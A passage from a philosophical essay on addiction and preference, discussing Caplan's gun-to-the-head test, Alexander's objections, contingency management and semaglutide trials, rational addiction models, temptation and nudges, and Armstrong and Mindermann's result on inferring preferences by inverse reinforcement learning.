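Watson's argument assumes that if somebody could have done a thing and didn't, there must be a further explanation, such as a choice or a misjudgement. Michael Smith disputes this in "Rational Capacities" (2003). A philosopher may fail to think of a reply to an objection even though she was capable of thinking of one and didn't choose to go blank. We say she was capable because she answers similar objections on other occasions. Likewise, we might find out whether the drinker was able to go home by looking at what he does in similar situations, including some where he has more reason to leave.

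### Constraints and extreme preferences

Bryan Caplan looks for evidence of this kind. His paper *The Economics of Szasz* (2006) takes up the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz's claim that mental illness is a "myth". Szasz accepted that people behave strangely or have trouble coping with life, but he thought that diagnosing their behaviour as an illness is an ethical judgement that only looks medical.

Caplan restates this in terms of consumer theory, in which what people buy depends on their preferences and a budget constraint, which limits what they can have. He models physical illness as a tighter constraint. For example, a woman with 24 hours to divide between walking and resting has fewer options when she has flu, whatever her preferences, because she can cover fewer miles in each hour of walking.

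Caplan doesn't see how substance abuse shrinks anyone's options in this way. He models it as an unusually strong taste for alcohol or drugs, and he interprets psychiatrists' diagnostic criteria accordingly. If someone neglects his work or family because of drinking, Caplan takes this to mean that the drinker likes alcohol enough to risk both. If he drinks when it is physically hazardous, Caplan infers that he will accept danger for it. Caplan calls a preference *extreme* if few people share or condone it and it has large consequences for the person's life, but such a preference still satisfies the axioms of choice theory. A heavy drinker who only wants to be left alone may rank his options more definitely than most people do.

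Caplan doesn't treat every symptom as a preference. He thinks that people who genuinely hallucinate are constrained, since nobody can see a blank wall just because he would like to. For unclear cases he proposes what he calls the *gun-to-the-head test*, which asks whether we can change somebody's behaviour purely by changing his incentives. It has two possible results:

- If pointing a gun at the drinker makes him stop, he was able to stop all along.
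- If it doesn't, he was very probably unable to, but not certainly. He may have been able to stop and preferred to die.

The table compares four men, all of whom drink when nobody threatens them.

| The man | Under threat | Was he able to go home? | Which did he judge better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He thinks the evening is worth the bad morning | goes home | yes | drinking |
| He thinks he should go home, and gives in | goes home | yes | going home |
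| He would rather die than go without a drink | drinks | yes | drinking |
| He has a craving that nothing could overcome | drinks | no | could be either |

When the threat works, we learn that the man could go home, but not whether he thought drinking was better. Caplan says that such a man could have acted differently and "preferred not to". For a man who drinks against his own judgement, this is true only if "preference" means whatever moves him to act. If it means his considered judgement, he preferred to go home.

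The test can't separate the first two men because the threat changes the consequences of drinking. A drink that would otherwise give them a bad morning would now get them killed. The man who gives in to drink already thought it best to abstain, and the gun gives him a strong enough motive to do so. His abstaining under threat is therefore no evidence that he endorsed his drinking when nobody was threatening him.

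Caplan uses the test to show that the drinker isn't ill, but it may also help the drinker's critics. It weakens his best excuse, that he couldn't have gone home. Critics who accuse him of choosing against his own judgement have to believe that he could have, and the test gives them a reason to believe it.

### Flu, shingles and migraine

In *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who has been answering Caplan since 2015, compares Alice, who has depression and an attention disorder, with Bob, an executive who has flu. Both would like to work long hours and be active afterwards, but both leave work early and lie in bed. Alexander asks why Bob should count as constrained and Alice as having unusual preferences. Someone who has slept for only an hour also works badly and wants to go home, and nobody would say that all is well because he is doing what he prefers.

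Caplan replied several years later in *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*. He says that flu reduces both what people can do and what they want to do. He says he can't lift as much weight when he is ill, for example. Someone who is "sick of" his job, by contrast, has lost only the desire to work. Alexander had also described a member of Alcoholics Anonymous who relapses after three years and is desperately ashamed. Caplan answers that Judas felt terrible remorse too, which doesn't show that he was sick, and that people often wish they had different preferences. In his view, anyone who does something either wanted to do it or had to.

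Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, finds the point about weights irrelevant, because being able to lift less isn't why people mind having flu. He once had a form of shingles that made him itch without a visible rash, and he scratched himself constantly. He would have stopped if somebody had threatened to shoot him for scratching, so by Caplan's test his illness was a preference for scratching. The test would also imply that a person with a migraine merely likes dark rooms, since she would go to a loud party to save her life.

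The test gives different results depending on whether we apply it to what a person does or to what he feels. One can reply that she can't stop the pain, whatever anyone threatens, but a depressed person can say the same about his sadness, and the drinker about his craving.

Beliefs raise the same problem. Caplan points out that patients often stop voicing their delusions when doctors threaten them with unpleasant treatment. Alexander says he firmly believes Greenland is in the northern hemisphere but would deny it to avoid electric shocks. Caplan had anticipated this objection with the case of the mathematician John Nash, who thought he was a godlike figure but behaved moderately to stay out of hospital. Caplan argues that if Nash had been unable to doubt that he was godlike, he would have expected to be able to free himself at any moment. The argument is clever but not conclusive, since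 people often fail to draw the consequences of what they believe.

### Goals and urges

Alexander suggests using *goals* for the preferences a person would like to have and *urges* for those he would rather not have. He asks us to imagine a machine that gives Caplan an irresistible urge to slap himself in the face. Caplan wouldn't enjoy the slapping or think it sensible, and he would lose his job and his friends because of it. Although he would be satisfying a preference, we would want to help him destroy the machine.

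In Alexander's model, which he takes from research on lampreys, the brain compares the strengths of competing plans and carries out the strongest. He follows an imaginary drinker whose goal is to stay sober and look after his family:

| What changes | Strength of staying sober | Strength of drinking | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 200 | drinks |
| He takes a drug that reduces his craving and joins Alcoholics Anonymous | 120 | 180 | drinks |
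| A therapist has him picture his family, and his boss threatens to fire him | 150 | 180 | drinks |
| He stakes $20,000 on staying sober and reads a book about self-control | 190 | 180 | stays sober |
| A friend dies, and he stops going to meetings | 170 | 200 | drinks |

A gun would add thousands to the strength of staying sober, so he would stay sober in every row. Without one, he drinks in four of the five rows, although his goal is to be sober in all of them. He is like the second man in Caplan's test, who thinks he should go home but gives in.

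Alexander adds that given these strengths, the decision couldn't have come out any other way. But in that sense nobody could ever have acted differently, even in picking Pepsi over Coke, so the drinker has no special excuse. Alexander's distinction between goals and urges is more useful, and it doesn't depend on this claim.

But the authority of goals is as doubtful as that of Frankfurt's desires about desires. In *Scott Alexander on human decision-making*, Kling considers someone who wakes up with a hangover and resolves never to get drunk again. That evening, in company, he wants another drink more than he wants to keep his resolution. Kling asks whether the drinker should get treatment and whether other people should push him into it, and finds no simple answer.

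Alexander also accuses Caplan of behaviourism, because the test considers only what people do. In *Mental Illness and Behaviorism*, Caplan answers a similar charge by saying that the real behaviourists are those who can't imagine that people do weird things because they genuinely want to. This is a fair answer when a drinker says he likes his life. But many drinkers say they want to stop, and Caplan suggests that expressing regret is a good way to avoid punishment. He therefore believes people when they endorse their behaviour and doubts them when they don't. To justify this, he would need independent evidence that the regretful ones are less reliable.

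### Abilities that come in degrees

In *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, Alexander argues that there is no sharp line between preferences and constraints. He can run about 5 km before he gets tired and stops. If a demon threatened to kill him, he might manage 7 km. With his family's lives and $1 million also at stake, he might drag himself to 7.1 km before collapsing. On Caplan's view, it seems, he merely preferred not to run 7.1 km but was unable to run 7.2. Alexander thinks both distances were hard for him in the same way, and that at some point the difficulty became too great for any incentive to overcome.

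In another of his examples, the demon puts a dimmer switch on the nerves in his legs. At 25% he can shamble a short distance in extreme pain, and at 24% he can't walk. It would be odd to feel sorry for him at 24% but tell him at 25% that he just doesn't like walking.

Caplan can accept an arbitrary cut-off point, because his test is only whether the man could walk, and at 25% he could. But the examples show that "he could have" is a poor reason for blaming somebody when we ignore what he would have had to go through. If going home would give the drinker a night of shaking and misery, that counts among the consequences of going home. A bad enough night might make drinking the better option, in which case he has a justification for staying and doesn't need an excuse.

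Kevin Corcoran, writing for Econlib, argues that the test relies on the hidden premise that people can always do whatever they can do under threat of death. His example is mothers who have lifted cars off their trapped children. He supposes that none of them could have lifted 500 pounds in a gym a week earlier, and it would be strange to conclude that they had merely preferred not to. If fear can increase what a person is able to do as well as what he wants to do, then a man who leaves the bar at gunpoint might not have been able to leave without the gun. Watson could say the same about the woman who takes a drink.

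This objection is stronger for lifting a car than for leaving a bar, because going home takes no unusual strength. It is also stronger over longer periods. Alexander points out that when he holds his breath, he always feels he could go on for one more second, but nothing could make him hold it for three minutes. Threatening the man with a gun may show that he can stay sober tonight, but not that he can stay sober for a year. Similarly, Procrastinate's ability to write on any given afternoon doesn't show that he would finish a review.

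Alexander also objects that some people fail to change even when they face death. A man with psychosis may keep attacking police who have warned they will shoot, because he thinks he is invincible. Caplan could say that the man preferred to attack and be shot. Alexander and Corcoran both complain that if Caplan can explain either result as a preference, no result could count against his view.

They are right that no result could show that somebody's behaviour wasn't a preference. Caplan allowed for this when he said that a person who doesn't respond to the threat may still have been able to change. But the test is still informative, because a threat that works is good evidence that the person could have done otherwise at that moment. The man with psychosis is a poor example for either side, since somebody who thinks bullets can't hurt him doesn't believe the threat has changed his incentives.

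### Paying people to stay sober

Researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence about incentives smaller than a threat at gunpoint. In *contingency management*, clinics reward patients, usually with vouchers or chances to win prizes, for proof that they haven't used a drug. Caplan cites Stephen Higgins and Nancy Petry (1999) for the claim that a high percentage of heavy users will stop for a moderate price.

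Petry and colleagues tried this with drinkers in "Give Them Prizes, and They Will Come" (2000). They randomly assigned 42 alcohol-dependent veterans either to standard outpatient treatment or to the same treatment plus chances to win prizes, which patients earned by passing breath tests and completing steps in their treatment. After eight weeks, 84% of the prize group were still in treatment, compared with 22% of the others, and 69% had not relapsed, compared with 39%. The trial was small, and a breath test detects only recent drinking.

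Larger reviews also find an effect, mostly for other drugs. Bolívar and colleagues (2021) combined 60 studies of patients taking medication for opioid addiction. Rewards improved abstinence by 0.58 standard deviations on average, so a typical patient with rewards did better than about 72% of those without. The effect shrinks once the rewards stop. Ginley and colleagues (2021) combined 23 randomised trials that followed patients for up to a year after treatment. The odds of abstinence were about 22% higher for patients who had received rewards, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 44%.

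So some people who would otherwise have used a drug can abstain when they have a modest reason to. This is better evidence of ordinary ability than abstaining at gunpoint would be, because a chance to win a prize is unlikely to give anyone unusual powers. But the results are averages, and about three in ten of the veterans who could win prizes relapsed anyway. They may have been unable to stop, or may have wanted a drink more than a chance at a prize.

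The patients in these trials had also entered treatment, so many presumably already wanted to stop. For them, a prize may have slightly strengthened that goal, like the $20,000 stake in Alexander's example. Caplan's hard-core drinker, who only wants to be left alone, is less likely to volunteer.

A reward changes the consequences of drinking, just as a threat does. In Bernheim's model, the drink was worth 1 to the man at six o'clock and going home was worth 0. If a clinic gave him a prize worth 2 that evening for going home, he would go, whichever of Bernheim's three interpretations was right.

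## Whether an intervention changes preferences or only choices

Suppose the clinic's prize works and the man goes home every evening. His doctor may say that he now prefers going home to drinking. This is true of his two acts, since he used to rank drinking first. But he may rank outcomes exactly as he always did:

a dull evening with a prize ≻ a pleasant evening with a bad morning ≻ a dull evening without a prize

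When the clinic offered the prize, the outcome of going home changed from the one at the bottom of this list to the one at the top.

Philosophers call a preference *derived* if a person has it because of other preferences and beliefs, and *fundamental* if it doesn't rest on any others. Derived preferences change all the time. A commuter who prefers the train to the bus will prefer the bus when she hears that the train drivers are on strike, but her goal of getting to work stays the same. It is more controversial whether fundamental preferences change, though news can apparently change them too. For example, news that his brother has died of drink may cause a man to lose his taste for bars, even though he always knew that drink could kill and infers nothing from the news.

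The argument in the drinker's defence held "his ranking" fixed without specifying whether this meant only his ranking of outcomes or also his ranking of acts. If only his ranking of outcomes is fixed, a critic can still want him to rank his acts differently, for instance because he is wrong about how drinking affects his sleep. Fixing his ranking of acts as well rules out that change.

### Six ways to get the man home

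| Intervention | Options | Beliefs | Ranking of acts | Ranking of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The town fines him $50 for each evening in the bar | same acts, but drinking costs more | he learns of the fine | reverses if the fine is big enough | same |
| He learns that drink wakes him at four | same | change | may reverse | same |
| A taxi comes at six unless he cancels it | almost the same | same, unless he takes the taxi as advice | disputed | same at first |
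| At breakfast he gets the bar to refuse him that evening | drinking is gone | he knows that it is gone | same, but he can't act on it | same |
| He takes a drug that reduces his craving | same | he may notice that drinks please him less | reverses if the drug works well enough | disputed |
| Over a year he comes to enjoy quiet evenings | same | he learns what they are like | reverses | changes, on most accounts |

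He might end up at home in every row, so his being there doesn't show which kind of change occurred. We could end the intervention and see what he does. If the town drops the fine and he goes back to the bar, he probably still ranks outcomes as before. The effect of paying patients to stay sober also shrinks once the payments stop, as we would expect if the payments had changed only what sobriety led to. But an effect that lasts is harder to interpret. He will still stay home next year because of what he learned about his sleep, even though what he fundamentally wants hasn't changed.

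### Constant tastes and changing prices

Some economists would deny that even the last row involves a change of taste. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no arguing about tastes"), compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everybody. People usually take the Latin phrase to mean that an argument has to stop when it reaches a difference in taste. Stigler and Becker think economists should never stop there and should keep looking for differences in prices and incomes.

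They distinguish the goods people buy from the things people ultimately want, which they call *commodities*. People produce commodities for themselves out of goods, time and skill. For example, a listener produces music appreciation out of hours of listening and what she has learned from earlier listening. A beginner might need two hours to get as much out of a string quartet as a practised listener gets in one. So people may listen more as they gain experience because the same appreciation takes them less time, not because they have come to care more about it.

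Heroin and alcohol produce the commodity "euphoria", but past use raises its price. Suppose that a drink used to give a man one unit of euphoria and now, after years of drinking, gives him half a unit, so he needs two drinks for each unit. If he cuts back from four units to three, he goes from four drinks a night to six. He drinks more and gets less euphoria, though his tastes haven't changed. If he cut back to one unit instead, he would go from four drinks to two. Stigler and Becker conclude that addiction results from an inelastic demand for euphoria, meaning that people don't cut back much when its price rises, whereas the usual view is that addiction makes demand inelastic.

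They treat advertising and fashion similarly. An advertisement persuades people, rightly or wrongly, that a product will give them more of something they already want. Someone who replaces last year's coat still wants the social distinction that the old coat used to give her.

An example in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) makes this approach look natural. A woman prefers a rollercoaster to a vintage steam train at twenty, but prefers the train at ninety. At both ages she prefers whatever gives her more physical pleasure, and only her body has changed. Pettigrew then considers someone who would rather see friends and volunteer than be a parent, but knows that after adopting a child they would prefer parenthood. It is hard to name anything this person wants both before and after adopting that parenthood provides only afterwards. "Fulfilment" would do, but only because we can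 use the word for whatever a person turns out to want.

### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, developed the account of addiction into a full model. A person's utility at any moment is u(y, c, S), where c is how much of the addictive good she consumes, y is her consumption of everything else, and S is a stock that measures her past consumption. In its simplest form, the stock grows when she consumes and fades at a rate δ:

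change in S = c − δS.

The function u never changes. Suppose that it gives the man these values for an evening:

| | Drinks | Goes home sober | What drinking gains him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little past drinking | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Years of heavy drinking | −2 | −10 | 8 |

Past drinking makes a heavy drinker worse off whether he drinks or stays sober, and a drink gives him less than it once did. But it makes sober evenings worse by more, so he now gains more by drinking instead of staying sober. A drink tonight also makes later evenings worse, because it adds to his past drinking. If drinking tonight gains a newcomer 3 and a heavy drinker 8, and the later harm is 5 for the newcomer and 6 for the heavy drinker, the newcomer goes home (3 − 5 = −2) and the heavy drinker drinks (8 − 6 = 2).

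If the harm had risen from 5 to 12, the heavy drinker would have gone home too. So it isn't enough for addiction that past use raises the value of present use. It has to raise it by more than it raises the future cost. For a simple version of the model, Becker and Murphy derive the condition

(σ + 2δ)a > b,

where σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, a is how much a larger stock raises the value of one more drink, and b is how much it raises the harm of adding to the stock. People who care less about the future are therefore more prone to harmful addictions. Becker and Murphy say that their concept of rationality is weak and allows any amount of discounting, so in their sense a man who ignores tomorrow completely can be rational.

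When the addiction is strong enough, the model has a tipping point. Someone whose stock is slightly below it drifts towards abstinence, while someone slightly above it drinks more and more. A divorce or a spell of unemployment can push a person's stock above the tipping point, and he may go on drinking heavily long after the trouble has passed. The function u stays the same throughout, which is another reason not to infer a new taste from a lasting change in behaviour.

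The model predicts that people will cut down now if they expect the price to rise later, since using less today makes it easier to use less then. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* reports that earlier evidence for this was very fragile and offers a better test, using American states that had passed a cigarette tax increase but not yet put it into effect. Consumption fell after the announcement. This is evidence that some smokers look ahead, but not that their tastes are constant, because a smoker who expected her tastes to change would also have a reason to prepare for the higher price.

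### Where the change has gone

The natural objection to these models is that they only move the change into another variable. The heavy drinker prefers having a drink tonight to going home, while the newcomer prefers going home. Becker and Murphy say both men have the same tastes but different stocks. We could equally say that a man's tastes are what his stock makes him want, so his tastes change when his stock does.

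However someone's ranking of options x changes from day to day, a single function u(x, S), where S is the date, can represent all of his rankings. Pairing each option with its menu made any set of choices fit one ranking in the same way. So the claim that tastes never change is consistent with any pattern of rankings unless we limit what S may be.

Becker and Murphy restrict their stock, which can only build up through consumption and fade over time. Stigler and Becker rely on the rule that people buy less of a commodity when its price rises. They don't claim to prove their hypothesis, and they expect economists to judge it by its results. They call it trivial in one respect, since it merely tells economists to apply ordinary economic reasoning as widely as possible. That advice has some merit, because anyone who explains each new fashion by a new taste will never ask what the fashion does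 for the people who follow it.

Stigler and Becker's other claim, that tastes hardly differ between people, is even harder to test. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014) measured attitudes to risk, competitiveness and confidence, and found that people differed considerably. Stigler and Becker could attribute these differences to people's past experiences.

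Richard Bradley objects that the assumptions needed to keep tastes constant may be as ad hoc as the changes in taste they replace. If preferences are states of mind, there is a further reason to doubt that tastes stay constant, because states of mind depend on the brain, which heroin and alcohol affect. It would be surprising if years of heavy drinking changed how much pleasure someone got from a drink but never changed how much they cared about pleasure.

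Bradley works with Jeffrey's version of decision theory, allows a person's desires to change as well as their beliefs, and asks how a change in one desire should affect the rest. Suppose the man thinks there is a 75% chance that he will get drunk if he goes to the bar. An evening there is worth 6 to him if he gets drunk (4 for being drunk and 2 for the company) and 2 if he stays sober, so the bar is worth 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5. Home is worth 3. Now he comes to dislike being drunk, and its value to him falls from 4 to −4. If he values the company as before and his beliefs stay the same, the bar is worth 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × 2 = −1, and he should now rank home first. Bradley's rule covers how the new dislike should change his ranking, but it doesn't explain why the man came to dislike being drunk.

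Dietrich and List do try to explain where such changes come from. In their theory, an option has various properties, and at any time only some of them motivate the agent. The agent also has a constant way of weighing sets of properties against each other. Suppose the bar offers company, going home keeps his wife's trust, and the man weighs them like this:

{trust} > {company} > {neither}

He ranks going home first if both properties motivate him, but he ranks the bar first if only the company does, because going home offers none. His ranking could switch every day between breakfast and six o'clock without his learning anything.

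Dietrich and List think this is more plausible than explaining every change as the result of new information. A rational person who knew at breakfast that he was about to learn something in favour of drinking would already take it into account. So if the man can predict his change of mind every day, he probably isn't learning anything. But their theory also treats how he weighs things as constant. If he came to weigh company above trust, they would have to say that his weighing had changed, and they don't explain how that happens.

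These theories differ mainly in whether they hold fixed a function of drinks and stocks, a weighing of properties, or only the desires that the change hasn't affected. Someone defending the drinker can call any of these "his ranking". But if his ranking is the weighing of trust and company, the defence no longer works at six o'clock, because a critic can say that he is overlooking something he gives more weight to.

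### Removing a drink from the menu

An intervention can also help the man without changing anything he wants. Gul and Pesendorfer, who wrote the essay on mindless economics, had shown how in a model of temptation in 2001. Dean (2022), in *Preference for Commitment*, sets it out for students. In standard theory a menu is worth as much as the best option on it, so taking an option away can never make anyone better off. Gul and Pesendorfer give each option x two numbers, its long-run utility u(x) and its temptation v(x), and say that a menu A is worth

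U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y each range over all the options in A. The agent takes the option with the highest u + v. He also pays a cost if he passes over something more tempting.

Suppose that u = 5 and v = 0 for going home, and that u = 2 and v = 2 for a drink.

| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value of the menu | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {home} | 5 | 0 | 5 | goes home |
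| {home, drink} | 5 | 2 | 3 | goes home |
| {drink} | 4 | 2 | 2 | drinks |

He goes home whether or not he can have a drink, but when he can, resisting it makes him worse off by 2. Taking the drink off the menu therefore makes him better off by 2 without changing his preferences or his behaviour. An observer couldn't see this benefit by watching him walk home, but he could reveal it by paying at breakfast to have the drink removed.

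If the drink is more tempting, with v = 4, its total is higher (2 + 4 = 6, against 5) and he drinks. The menu is then worth 6 − 4 = 2, so taking the drink away sends him home and makes him better off by 3. Ahmed's guest had this kind of reason to ask for a single glass of wine, because she would otherwise have had two. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a man who is sure he would resist also has a reason to bind himself.

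The model treats going home after resisting a drink as worse than going home when there was no drink to resist. This is a re-description, like Maurice's, but it is easier to test because the man in the bar can choose in advance between an evening with temptation and one without.

People also pay to restrict themselves when they expect their preferences to change. Pettigrew describes someone who, at one o'clock, would rather spend five minutes on social media than not log on, and would rather not log on than stay for half an hour. Once he has logged on, he will want to stay for the half hour. So he has a reason to install an app that logs him off after five minutes, if it doesn't cost too much. We can't tell from the purchase alone whether his preferences change once he is online or whether his preferences and the temptation are both constant. We could tell if he were certain that he would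 log off in time without the app, because he would then pay for it only if he found the temptation hard to resist.

Even this is hard to establish in practice. Dean points out that the values in the table could come from a man who never tries to resist. If he is tempted half the time and always drinks when tempted, the menu {home, drink} is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 2 = 3.5 to him, which also lies between 5 and 2.

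The benefit also depends on people knowing how tempted they will be. Dean imagines a dieter who signs a contract to pay $2 if she eats a burger. Salad has a long-run utility of 5 and a burger 1, or −1 after the payment. She expects the contract to make her choose the salad, but she has underestimated the temptation. She eats the burger and pays, so she gets −1 instead of the 1 she would have got without the contract. A person may also want to keep an option because she doesn't know what she will feel like later. The drinker might regret having barred himself if a friend turned out to be celebrating a birthday.

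### Nudges and people who haven't made up their minds

The taxi that comes unless the man cancels it is a *nudge*, a way of presenting options that predictably affects what people choose. Supporters of nudges often say that they leave people's goals alone. That claim is easiest to believe if the man already ranks his options but sometimes fails to act on the ranking.

Raskoff, in *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences*, considers people who have no ranking to act on. Alex has to choose between oatmeal and pancakes, and values both health and taste, but has never settled how to trade one off against the other. Like the woman who couldn't rank a university post against a job in industry, Alex might stay undecided even if the pancakes became slightly cheaper.

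Raskoff is more concerned with choices such as careers and medical treatments. Suppose that somebody nudges a student who can't rank law against philosophy into becoming a lawyer. Raskoff thinks two things could go wrong:

- The student may *drift*. She becomes a lawyer because it was the easiest thing to do, and never settles whether she wants to be one. The nudge has changed her choice but not her preferences.
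- She may *adapt*. After some years as a lawyer, she comes to prefer it because it is what she is used to. The nudge has then changed her preferences too, though not at the time.

Raskoff thinks adapting is arguably worse, because the person who designed the nudge has in effect chosen the student's preferences for her. She calls this a loss of *formative autonomy*, which people exercise when they decide for themselves how to weigh their values.

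An application form that happens to be short is different from one that somebody shortened in order to produce lawyers, even though the student's decision might have depended on which form was shorter if nobody had nudged her. Raskoff allows that interfering with formative autonomy isn't always wrong, and admits that she doesn't know how anyone could settle incomplete preferences rationally. The objection also matters more for a career than for breakfast, since few people form their character by choosing what to eat.

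If the man in the bar has no settled view of what an hour there is worth, the taxi may get him home without correcting any mistake. After a month of going home, he may come to prefer it, but that wouldn't show that he had preferred it all along.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, think preferences change often, because people's behaviour shapes their preferences as well as the reverse. They are particularly worried about AI systems that recommend songs or videos. Such a system learns from what a user clicks on and offers more of the same, and the user may come to like what it offers. Franklin and colleagues define a preference as any mental process, conscious or not, that makes someone like or dislike something. This is much broader than Hausman's total ranking, so more changes count as changes of preference. On their definition,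 a craving is a preference, so a drug that reduces it changes what the man prefers.

### Semaglutide

Such a drug may already exist. Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, treats diabetes and obesity. In *Ozempic-Like Drugs Could Have a Surprising Effect on Alcohol Cravings*, Öz (2026) reports that some people taking such drugs order a drink they would normally enjoy and find they barely want it.

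Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, randomly assigned 48 adults who had the disorder but weren't seeking treatment to weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. According to the review *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface*, low doses of semaglutide reduced participants' weekly craving, how much they drank in a laboratory test, and how much they drank on the days they drank. It didn't significantly reduce the number of days on which they drank.

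In a larger Danish trial, published in 2026, Mette Kruse Klausen and colleagues gave a higher dose of semaglutide or a placebo to 108 people who had both alcohol use disorder and obesity and who wanted treatment. HealthDay's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists May Be Treatment for Alcohol Use Disorder* (2026) reports that the share of heavy drinking days fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and by 26.4 points with the placebo. That is about 12 fewer heavy drinking days in a 30-day month with semaglutide and 8 fewer with the placebo. The trial lasted 26 weeks, and 88 people completed it. Since everyone in it had obesity, the result may not hold for drinkers without obesity.

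Another trial tested semaglutide as a daily pill. The trial missed its main target, according to *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink* (Hedrih, 2026). People who took the drug didn't drink less often, and it didn't eliminate their craving in the laboratory, but they had fewer days of heavy drinking. *Zayıflama iğneleri fazla yağların önüne geçmek için kullanılıyordu*, in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit, appears to describe the same trial. It says that the trial had 50 participants and lasted eight weeks, and that those on semaglutide reported less craving from day to day.

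Suppose the man takes semaglutide and drinks less. An economist who defines preference by choice will say that the drug has changed his preferences and that there is nothing more to find out.

Stigler and Becker would have to say that his tastes are the same and that the drug has changed what a drink does for him. The psychiatrist Manassa Hany, in HealthDay's *Ozempic Can Curb Cravings in Alcohol Use Disorder, Landmark Trial Finds* (2026), suggests that patients may get less pleasure from alcohol. But this suggestion fits poorly with Stigler and Becker's account of addiction. When years of drinking halved the euphoria he got from each drink, the man drank more to make up for it, so he should also drink more if semaglutide reduces the pleasure. Becker and Murphy can explain the drug's effect better, since they allow people to spend money on reducing their stock of past consumption. If semaglutide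 works as though it reduced that stock, he gains less by drinking and so drinks less.

In Gul and Pesendorfer's terms, semaglutide might reduce v without changing u. If a drink has u = 2 and v = 4, the man drinks. If the drug lowers v to 2, he goes home but has to make an effort, and if it lowers v to 0, he goes home easily. His long-run ranking puts going home first in all three cases. The drug might also work by keeping the sight of the bottles from capturing his attention. In the theory Bernheim and Rangel (2002) present in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, mechanisms such as attention affect what people do independently of their preferences.

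Hany also mentions that semaglutide slows the emptying of the stomach, so people don't feel like eating. If a third beer now makes the man uncomfortably full, the drug works like the town's fine. He still ranks outcomes as he did before, but drinking now leads to a worse outcome.

The reports of reduced craving are some evidence that semaglutide does more than make people feel full. They don't show whether it lowers v or changes u, because a man who had stopped valuing his evenings in the bar would also report less craving. And if people drink less on each occasion but just as often, the drug may not have reversed anyone's ranking of drinking and going home. The man might still go to the bar every evening but have two drinks instead of five.

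It helps to know what the man wanted before he took the drug. The people in the Danish trial had come for treatment, so most of them presumably already wanted to drink less, and the drug helped them do so. We can't assume this about the participants in the 2025 trial. Before the first dose, a doctor could ask the man whether he would like a drug that made him lose interest in alcohol. If he says yes and then, once he is taking the drug, goes home, it has probably weakened a craving he regarded as a nuisance. If he thinks his evenings are worth the bad mornings, he has a reason to refuse. The clearest case of a drug changing what someone fundamentally wants might be a contented drinker who took semaglutide only to lose weight and found, a few months later, that he no longer saw any point in going to the bar.

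## Whether behaviour alone can tell irrationality from unusual preferences

A doctor could ask the man, before his first dose of semaglutide, whether he would like to lose interest in alcohol. Suppose instead that she can only watch him, for as long as she likes and in any situation. She wants to know whether he drinks because he values drinking or because he fails to act on what he values. Bernheim's three interpretations predict the same choice in every case, which suggests that she can't tell. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general result.

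They write about *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a computer program observes what somebody does and tries to work out what that person wants. Their model has three parts:

- A *policy*, π, is a rule that gives the person's action in every situation.
- A *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person values it.
- A *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a policy. It includes the person's reasoning, biases and lapses.

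A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with a policy if p(R) = π. At least three pairs are compatible with a policy of drinking every evening:

| The man | Reward for drinking | Reward for going home | How his planner picks an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maximiser who values drink | 1 | 0 | takes the highest reward |
| A minimiser who disvalues drink | −1 | 0 | takes the lowest reward |
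| A man of habit with no preferences | 0 | 0 | drinks, whatever the rewards are |

The first man is perfectly rational, the second always does what he values least, and the third values nothing. We can extend all three cases to any other situation by replacing drinking with whatever the man does there.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is that one such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the policy. So the man might value only sobriety, or only chess, and still drink every evening.

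Watching for longer wouldn't help the doctor, because the theorem already assumes that she knows his whole policy, including what he would do if she added lemonade to the menu, offered him a prize or threatened him with a gun. If he goes home at gunpoint, then the maximiser values going home at gunpoint, the minimiser disvalues it and the man of habit does it out of habit. Asking him what he wants doesn't help either, since his answer is another action that all three pairs can explain.

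The problem is much milder if we assume that people are roughly rational. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) covers people who choose better options more often, according to a known formula, and who discount the future at a known rate. Their behaviour determines their reward function except for a *potential*, which is an amount they gain on entering a situation and lose, after discounting, on leaving it. We can't tell whether the man gains 5 units for walking into the bar if he loses them however he leaves, but this doesn't affect whether he prefers a drink or a lemonade once he is there.

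Without such an assumption, someone who wants to help the man can go badly wrong. Suppose he values one of drinking and going home at 1 and the other at −1, and she doesn't know which. If she guesses wrong, he gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. If she tosses a coin, he gets 0 on average, a loss of 1 whichever he prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, in general, no helper can be sure of doing better than this. Whatever she does, the loss under some reward function is at least half the loss from the worst possible mistake.

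The theorem is a problem for people who think that preferences are states of mind and hope to discover them from behaviour alone, but not for an economist who defines preference by choice.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the three odd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be, although the minimiser looks needlessly complicated. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

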